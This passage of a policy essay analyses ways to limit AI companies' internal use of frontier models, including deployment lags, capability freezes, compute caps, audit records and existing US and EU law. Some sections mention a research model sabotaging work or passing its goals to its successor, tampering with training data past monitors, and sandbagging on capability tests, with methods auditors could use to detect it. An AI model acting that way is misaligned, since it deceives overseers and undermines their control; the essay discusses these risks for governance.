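Any such rule needs a clear starting date. In annawang's version, a restricted period starts when the developer sends an auditor a hash, a short fingerprint calculated from a checkpoint's exact parameters. The period would be ten days at first and perhaps 90 later. During it, staff may continue to train that checkpoint but may otherwise use it only for safety testing. Blocking training as well would give developers a reason to submit fewer checkpoints for testing, and improvements in training methods would accumulate unused.

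The same proposal exempts harmless models by setting a fixed minimum level of capability, and it penalizes developers that wrongly claim an exemption. In an emergency, the auditor can allow early use of one named checkpoint for a specific incident, for example to counter a model that is already causing damage.

A developer cannot avoid the rule through a series of small changes if it must compare every checkpoint in a model family with the last model to complete its wait. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* describes a system that a company assesses in January and then fine-tunes every day. Each change looks immaterial, but by March the system may be far more capable. If the January version was the last to complete its wait, the developer would have to compare the March version with that version, not with the previous day's.

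The AI Futures Project's proposed nine-month lag would slow research. It would also delay the point at which a model used in research is capable enough to sabotage that work or pass its own goals on to the next model. The public would probably also get each model before the company's own researchers could use it.

A rule based purely on age can bar a weak new model and allow a stronger old one, as the three-month rule in the table does. Lifland and Dean's alternative wording would let researchers use any model no more capable than those their company had trained by the cut-off date. This wording doesn't bar small models just for being new, but it requires someone to measure capability, which a pure age limit does not.

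Age limits also affect companies unequally, depending on when their models improved most. In early December 2026, a nine-month lag would let researchers use models trained by early March. Anthropic began using the first version of Mythos Preview internally on 24 February, according to the AI Futures Project's *Beware delaying public deployment*. If that version was about as good as Fable 5, going back to it from Fable 5.2 would leave 61–72% of the research speed, using the earlier conversion from index points. OpenAI's best released model that old would be GPT-5.4, nearly 18 points below GPT-6.2 Astra, and going back to it would leave only 47–60%. Moving the start date by a few weeks could change which company loses more.

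### Tying internal use to public release

A waiting period might encourage developers to keep models secret for longer, since they would gain nothing from preparing a release while their own staff waited. Patel (2026), in *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models*, would therefore bar companies from using a model to build its successor until the public had been able to use it for at least 90 days.

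Patel argues that a model too dangerous to release is even less suitable for building its successor, in reply to the objection that the best models may soon be that dangerous. If a company's monitors cannot catch a model helping someone make a biological weapon, they are unlikely to catch it tampering with the next model's training data. The company could release a version with safeguards. In Patel's example, Anthropic could have used Mythos for AI research once Fable, the version with stronger safeguards, had been public for long enough.

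Patel also expects that, without such a rule, the leading companies will stop releasing anything close to their best models. Preparing a release takes effort that could go into research, and the companies may expect to earn much more by reaching superintelligence first.

Brinton, in *If it's not safe for the public*, proposes a simpler rule under which developers may use only publicly released models for internal research. Brinton calculates from METR's data that Anthropic's best internal model was about five points ahead of its best public one, on average, between late February and late September 2026. Going back five points would leave 81–87% of the speed.

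Patel's 90-day rule would slow research more. The best models have recently improved by 27 points a year, or almost seven points in 90 days. A company that kept its present release schedule would have to use models nearly 12 points behind its newest, and would keep 60–71% of its research speed. If it could release each model as soon as training finished, the gap would be almost seven points and it would keep 75–82%. The rule would reward companies for releasing models sooner, although they would still need time to build safeguards.

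Rivals are again the weakness, because unless the rule also covers models bought from others, a competitor could use the new model for research from the day of its release while its developer waited. Patel suggests that public models might refuse to do frontier AI research, mainly to keep foreign adversaries from using them this way. *Beware delaying public deployment* says faster AI research elsewhere is plausibly the biggest drawback of public release, but it still favours public release before internal use for models that can nearly automate AI research.

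Jeremy Howard proposes barring only the leading company from using its top model for frontier research, which would deliberately give rivals that advantage. His reasons, in the thread that Willison quotes, include avoiding a dangerous imbalance of power. In the worked example, the leader would drop from a multiplier of 3 to 2.8, relying on the rival's service, while the rival would rise from 2.8 to 3 by buying the leader's. Someone would also have to decide which company was in the lead, which is hard when two are roughly tied.

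### Measuring capability

A capability freeze more directly targets what makes a model useful for research. It covers a strong old model as well as a strong new one, and it does not become easier to satisfy as models age. The AI Futures Project suggests a threshold on the Epoch Capabilities Index as an alternative to its nine-month lag. The project might raise the threshold over time, because it thinks a single country could keep a fixed threshold only if that threshold were fairly high.

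Measurement error matters most close to the line. Epoch's 90% interval for Claude Opus 5 was almost six points wide, which implies a standard error of about 1.8. With an error of that size, a model two points above the line would have about a one in eight chance of scoring below it. Regulators could set the line three points lower to be safe, but that could reduce companies' research speed by another 8–12%. They would also have to decide what to do when a recalculated Epoch score puts a permitted model above the line.

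The choice of index also matters, because two indices can rank the same two models differently. The AI Futures Project would keep a single index but might focus it on risky abilities, such as automating AI research, and would include private tests that developers cannot practise on.

A narrower index would also help with specialised models. Patel points out that a company's research model doesn't need to be good at making animated videos or slide presentations. Without cheating, a company could leave such skills out of training and produce an excellent research assistant that scores badly on a general index.

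A company could also cheat by training a model to do badly on the tests, which researchers call sandbagging. The AI Futures Project thinks auditors could probably detect this. They could fine-tune the model on AI research tasks to bring out any suppressed ability, and use AI to search the company's research for signs that it had trained the model to underperform. These checks require access to the model and to internal records, so a regulator that saw only the final scores could not run either check.

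Researchers could also keep a permitted model and improve everything around it, by the methods described earlier. To prevent this, the rule could require the model to be tested with the company's best harness, and retested whenever the harness changed substantially. According to *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI can similarly oblige a provider to update its report on a model that gains new tools or more computing time during use, but the provider judges whether the change is material. A freeze would need an outsider to make that judgement.

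An imperfect measure may still be good enough for slowing research. If it misses a few models that are two points over the limit, the authority loses a small part of the slowdown it wanted. The same error would be unacceptable in a threshold meant to exclude one dangerous ability.

### Customers, safety researchers and weaker companies

Lifland and Dean distinguish internal-only rules from uniform ones. An internal-only freeze on each company's own models doesn't directly affect customers, but AI research keeps 93% of its speed in the worked example. A uniform freeze slows research more because it takes the strongest models away from everyone, including hospitals and software firms that have nothing to do with AI research.

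A compromise would leave the models on sale but forbid anyone to use them for AI research. Suppliers could help enforce the ban, since Anthropic's classifiers already catch some of this work. But most AI research looks like ordinary programming, and classifiers strict enough to catch it would block many other customers, so the ban would have to rely mainly on checks at the few companies that train frontier models.

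Safety research would also lose its best tools unless the rule exempted it. The AI Futures Project would ideally exempt testing, safety research and monitoring, but would drop the exemptions if they made the rule too complicated or too easy to evade. It doubts that regulators can tell safety research from capabilities research, since much of the work is both and the company knows far more about it than regulators do.

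Requiring companies to publish their safety research could remove the need to distinguish it from capabilities research. Each company would set aside a minimum share of its computing power for safety research and publish the results and most of the code. A company that used this computing power to improve its models would pay for all the work but share the benefit with its competitors. However, researchers may avoid testing the company's real systems if they have to publish how those systems work. The AI Futures Project therefore proposes starting at about 5% of computing power, which would be acceptable even if companies spent all of it on capabilities, and raising the share to perhaps 25% once the arrangement worked.

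A freeze also restricts companies that are behind the leader. In the example, the leader's multiplier falls from 3 to 1.9, so it keeps 63% of its speed. A weaker company whose best model gave it a multiplier of 2.2 would also fall to 1.9 and keep 86%. A company with no model above the line would lose no speed at first, but it could not use one above the line if it later built one. The weaker companies therefore lose less and catch up somewhat, though the leader keeps its larger supply of chips. They may object that the danger came from somebody else's model. But if the order exempted them, they could supply models above the line to the leader's researchers and everyone else's.

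### Foreign models

An American order cannot stop a Chinese company from using its own models or publishing new ones. If the freeze exempted foreign open-weight models, it would weaken as those models improved. Once one reached a multiplier of 2.8, the leader's residual speed would rise from 63% to 93%. An American authority can prevent this by forbidding companies under its jurisdiction to use any model above the line, wherever it comes from. Companies could still download the parameters, so enforcing the rule would depend on inspections.

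The larger objection is that China could overtake the United States. The AI Futures Project estimates that the American lead is about four to eight months, but that China would need about a year to catch up if American companies halted. Chinese developers learn a lot by distilling American models and adopting American algorithms, and a halt would give them less to copy. American companies could also speed up again if Chinese dominance became imminent.

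Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, relies instead on computing power, in which the United States has an advantage of about nine to one. That advantage should matter more as AI takes over more research, because chips will increasingly run the AI researchers as well as their experiments. Parrack says the argument could fail, for example if China pooled its chips while American companies kept theirs separate, or if export controls broke down.

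Both replies support a temporary slowdown. They are much weaker as arguments for a permanent freeze at today's level, because China would eventually pass that level.

### Checking which model researchers use

An auditor can check fairly easily that a company's main research cluster has stopped running a model. It is much harder to show that nobody is using the model anywhere. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, lists what an auditor of a deployment lag would have to establish:

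- No internal workload runs a restricted model.
- The workloads that the company describes as customer use really are customer use.
- Publicly available models, whether the company's own or a rival's, are not doing AI research whose results the company then uses.
- The auditor knows about all the company's chips.

Lifland argues that almost every plan to slow AI development needs verified records of computing power. Larsen and Dean propose a log of every computing job that records who ran it, when, and on which chips. For jobs that run a finished model, the log would also name the model. The company would publish a summary, perhaps every two weeks. Larsen and Dean think auditors could, with additional measures, keep the error to about 6% of computing power even if the company tried to deceive them.

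An error of 6% could still be serious for a halt. If a company uses 64% of its computing power for capabilities research, as in Larsen and Dean's example, and a fifth of that runs agents, the agents use about 13% of the total. Hiding 6% of the total could then keep almost half of them running on the halted model. Interviews with staff and protection for whistleblowers would help, because a company could hardly hide work on that scale from its own researchers.

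### When the model itself is the danger

An order that names a single model slows research by only two days a month in the example, which is an advantage if the aim is to contain that model. The AI Futures Project describes a case in which a company catches a model trying to make its successor share its own goals. Slowing down would probably help, but the company mainly needs to take that model out of use until it has safeguards that work. A nine-month lag would allow the model again once it was old enough, and a capability limit above its score would never have covered it.

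An order against one model also needs less preparation. Officials do not have to choose an index or classify research, and the company can obey within hours.

The order needs a precise description of the model. A hash identifies one set of parameters exactly, but one more training step changes the hash. A marketing name is worse, because an internal version may not have one. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* notes that companies can turn one assessed system into many variants, each adapted to a different purpose. An order should therefore cover the model's copies, every version trained further from it and other checkpoints from the same training run. For example, Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share an underlying model, so an order that described only Fable 5's parameters might have left Mythos 5 in use.

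If the predecessor may share the fault, the order should cover the whole family until tests show which models are safe. If the fault appeared late in the training of one model, the predecessor may be the safest replacement. Models distilled from the halted one also need testing, because they were trained on its answers.

An order against a named model also gives officials more opportunity to punish a company they dislike. The AI Futures Project makes a similar point when it compares case-by-case judgements of risk with limits on computing power, which apply equally to all frontier companies. June's order was open to this suspicion because other companies' models could find the same vulnerabilities. Amodei's proposed blocking power would apply only to unacceptable risks, under a defined procedure meant to prevent arbitrary or secret decisions. Lifland supports the power but doubts that any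 procedure can avoid disputed judgements while risk assessment is so undeveloped.

An authority could name a dangerous model in an immediate order and use a standing lag or freeze to control the general pace of research.

### Limiting computing power instead

A cap on research compute avoids substitution, because switching to a rival's or an open-weight model does not give researchers more chips. This holds only if the cap also counts research they pay others to run. Larsen and Dean count any work that improves capabilities, even if it also improves safety.

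METR attributes about 80% of Anthropic's acceleration to AI, but Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that the company also had good reason to buy more research compute as AI made its staff more productive. Allowing for that reduces AI's share to less than half. By the earlier calculation, removing every AI model would then leave Anthropic with more than 75% of its present speed, rather than 60%.

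Tadepalli uses a formula from Ryan Greenblatt in which progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45. Cutting capabilities compute from 64% of a company's total to 15% leaves 23% of it. If the cut affected only experiments, research would continue at 0.23^0.45, or about 52%, of its previous speed. Running fewer agents as well would slow it further, to 23% if effective labour fell by as much as compute. Even 52% is below the 63% that the stricter freeze leaves in the worked example.

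The cap has costs of its own:

- The company must record and classify nearly everything its chips do. An undetected error of 6% of total computing power would turn a 15% cap into one of 21%.
- A cap set as a percentage weakens as the company buys chips. If its total doubles, 15% buys as much research compute as 30% did before. *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary* avoids this with a hard limit on total research compute, a progressive tax below the limit and a separate limit on individual training runs.
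- A dangerous model can stay in use under the cap.

Customers gain some of the freed computing power at once but wait longer for better models. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) models this trade-off by comparing two sources of computing power for additional safety research, customers and capabilities research. If better models would improve customers' services by more than a certain threshold, customers lose less when the computing power is taken from them directly. Otherwise, they lose less when it comes from capabilities research.

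In Gan's baseline, moving computing power from customers to safety research early on reduces the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 51%. Under the best rule tested, also cutting capabilities research lowered it by at most one more percentage point. That result depends on a limit on how much service customers may lose, and on assumptions about how quickly safety research reduces risk. Still, it suggests that a cap is worthwhile mainly if slower progress itself makes people safer, for example by giving governments time to respond, and not just because the freed chips can run safety experiments.

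If an authority combined a cap with a lag or freeze, as Lifland and Dean would prefer, it could use largely the same records to help enforce both.

### What current law allows

American and European laws already require developers to assess and report some risks of internal use, but none clearly lets an authority impose a general lag or freeze on that use.

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect at the start of 2027, have nearly identical provisions requiring a large developer to review its assessments of catastrophic risk when it decides to release a frontier model or to "use it extensively internally". Neither law defines extensive use, and each company decides which changes to a model are large enough to require a new disclosure. Officials cannot independently verify companies' quarterly summaries, according to *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*. RAISE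 also requires large developers to register, so New York will know which companies the law covers, but not which models they use internally. Neither law appears to let officials order a company to stop using a model.

A federal bill of September 2025, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, would go further by letting the Department of Energy demand a developer's code, training data and model parameters. The bill would ban developers from deploying a model without complying, but it defines deployment as giving access to somebody outside the company. A company could therefore keep a model internal for years without triggering the ban.

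Export control is the only power the US government has used to take models away from a developer's staff. It can name a model, as June's directive did, and requires no measure of capability. But it covers internal use only when a foreign person has access, so it is poorly suited to a lag or freeze, which should depend on what people do with a model rather than their nationality.

The AI Futures Project thinks the government could already require American companies to slow down with almost no further preparation, though it adds that some measures may need approval from Congress. Creating an agency with the power to compel audits might also need that approval. The project's view is more a judgement about what is practical than a legal analysis, and a company that lost months of research to such an order would probably challenge it in court.

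The EU's AI Act is broader, covering systems that a company puts into service "for own use", which can include internal deployment. It exempts systems built and used only for scientific research, but *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* argues that using AI to speed up the development of commercial models should not qualify. The Act's rules for general-purpose models came into force in August 2025 and became enforceable in August 2026, according to GovAI's *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK*.

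Under Article 93 of the Act, the European Commission can request that a provider reduce a serious systemic risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall a model from the market. The provider's own researchers could keep using a model withdrawn from the market. The power to request risk reduction might cover internal use, but the article does not mention it. Even if that power does cover internal use, OpenAI and Anthropic do most of their research in the United States and might comply by cutting off only their staff in Europe.

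European regulators also learn less about internal models than about products. Companies give them a general description of their safety procedures, but owe a detailed report on a particular model only when they place that model on the market. Many existing rules thus become stricter when a model is released, and *Beware delaying public deployment* warns that this may encourage companies to keep their best models internal for longer. A halt order that covered only released models would create the same incentive.

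A new law could give a regulator power over internal use, require records of computing power and define which models it covers. Amodei wants federal law to set a minimum and let states go further in most areas, and Mowshowitz (2026) strongly agrees in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. California or New York, which already require reports, could then add a power to halt internal use. But if only one state did so, a company could try to move the restricted research elsewhere.
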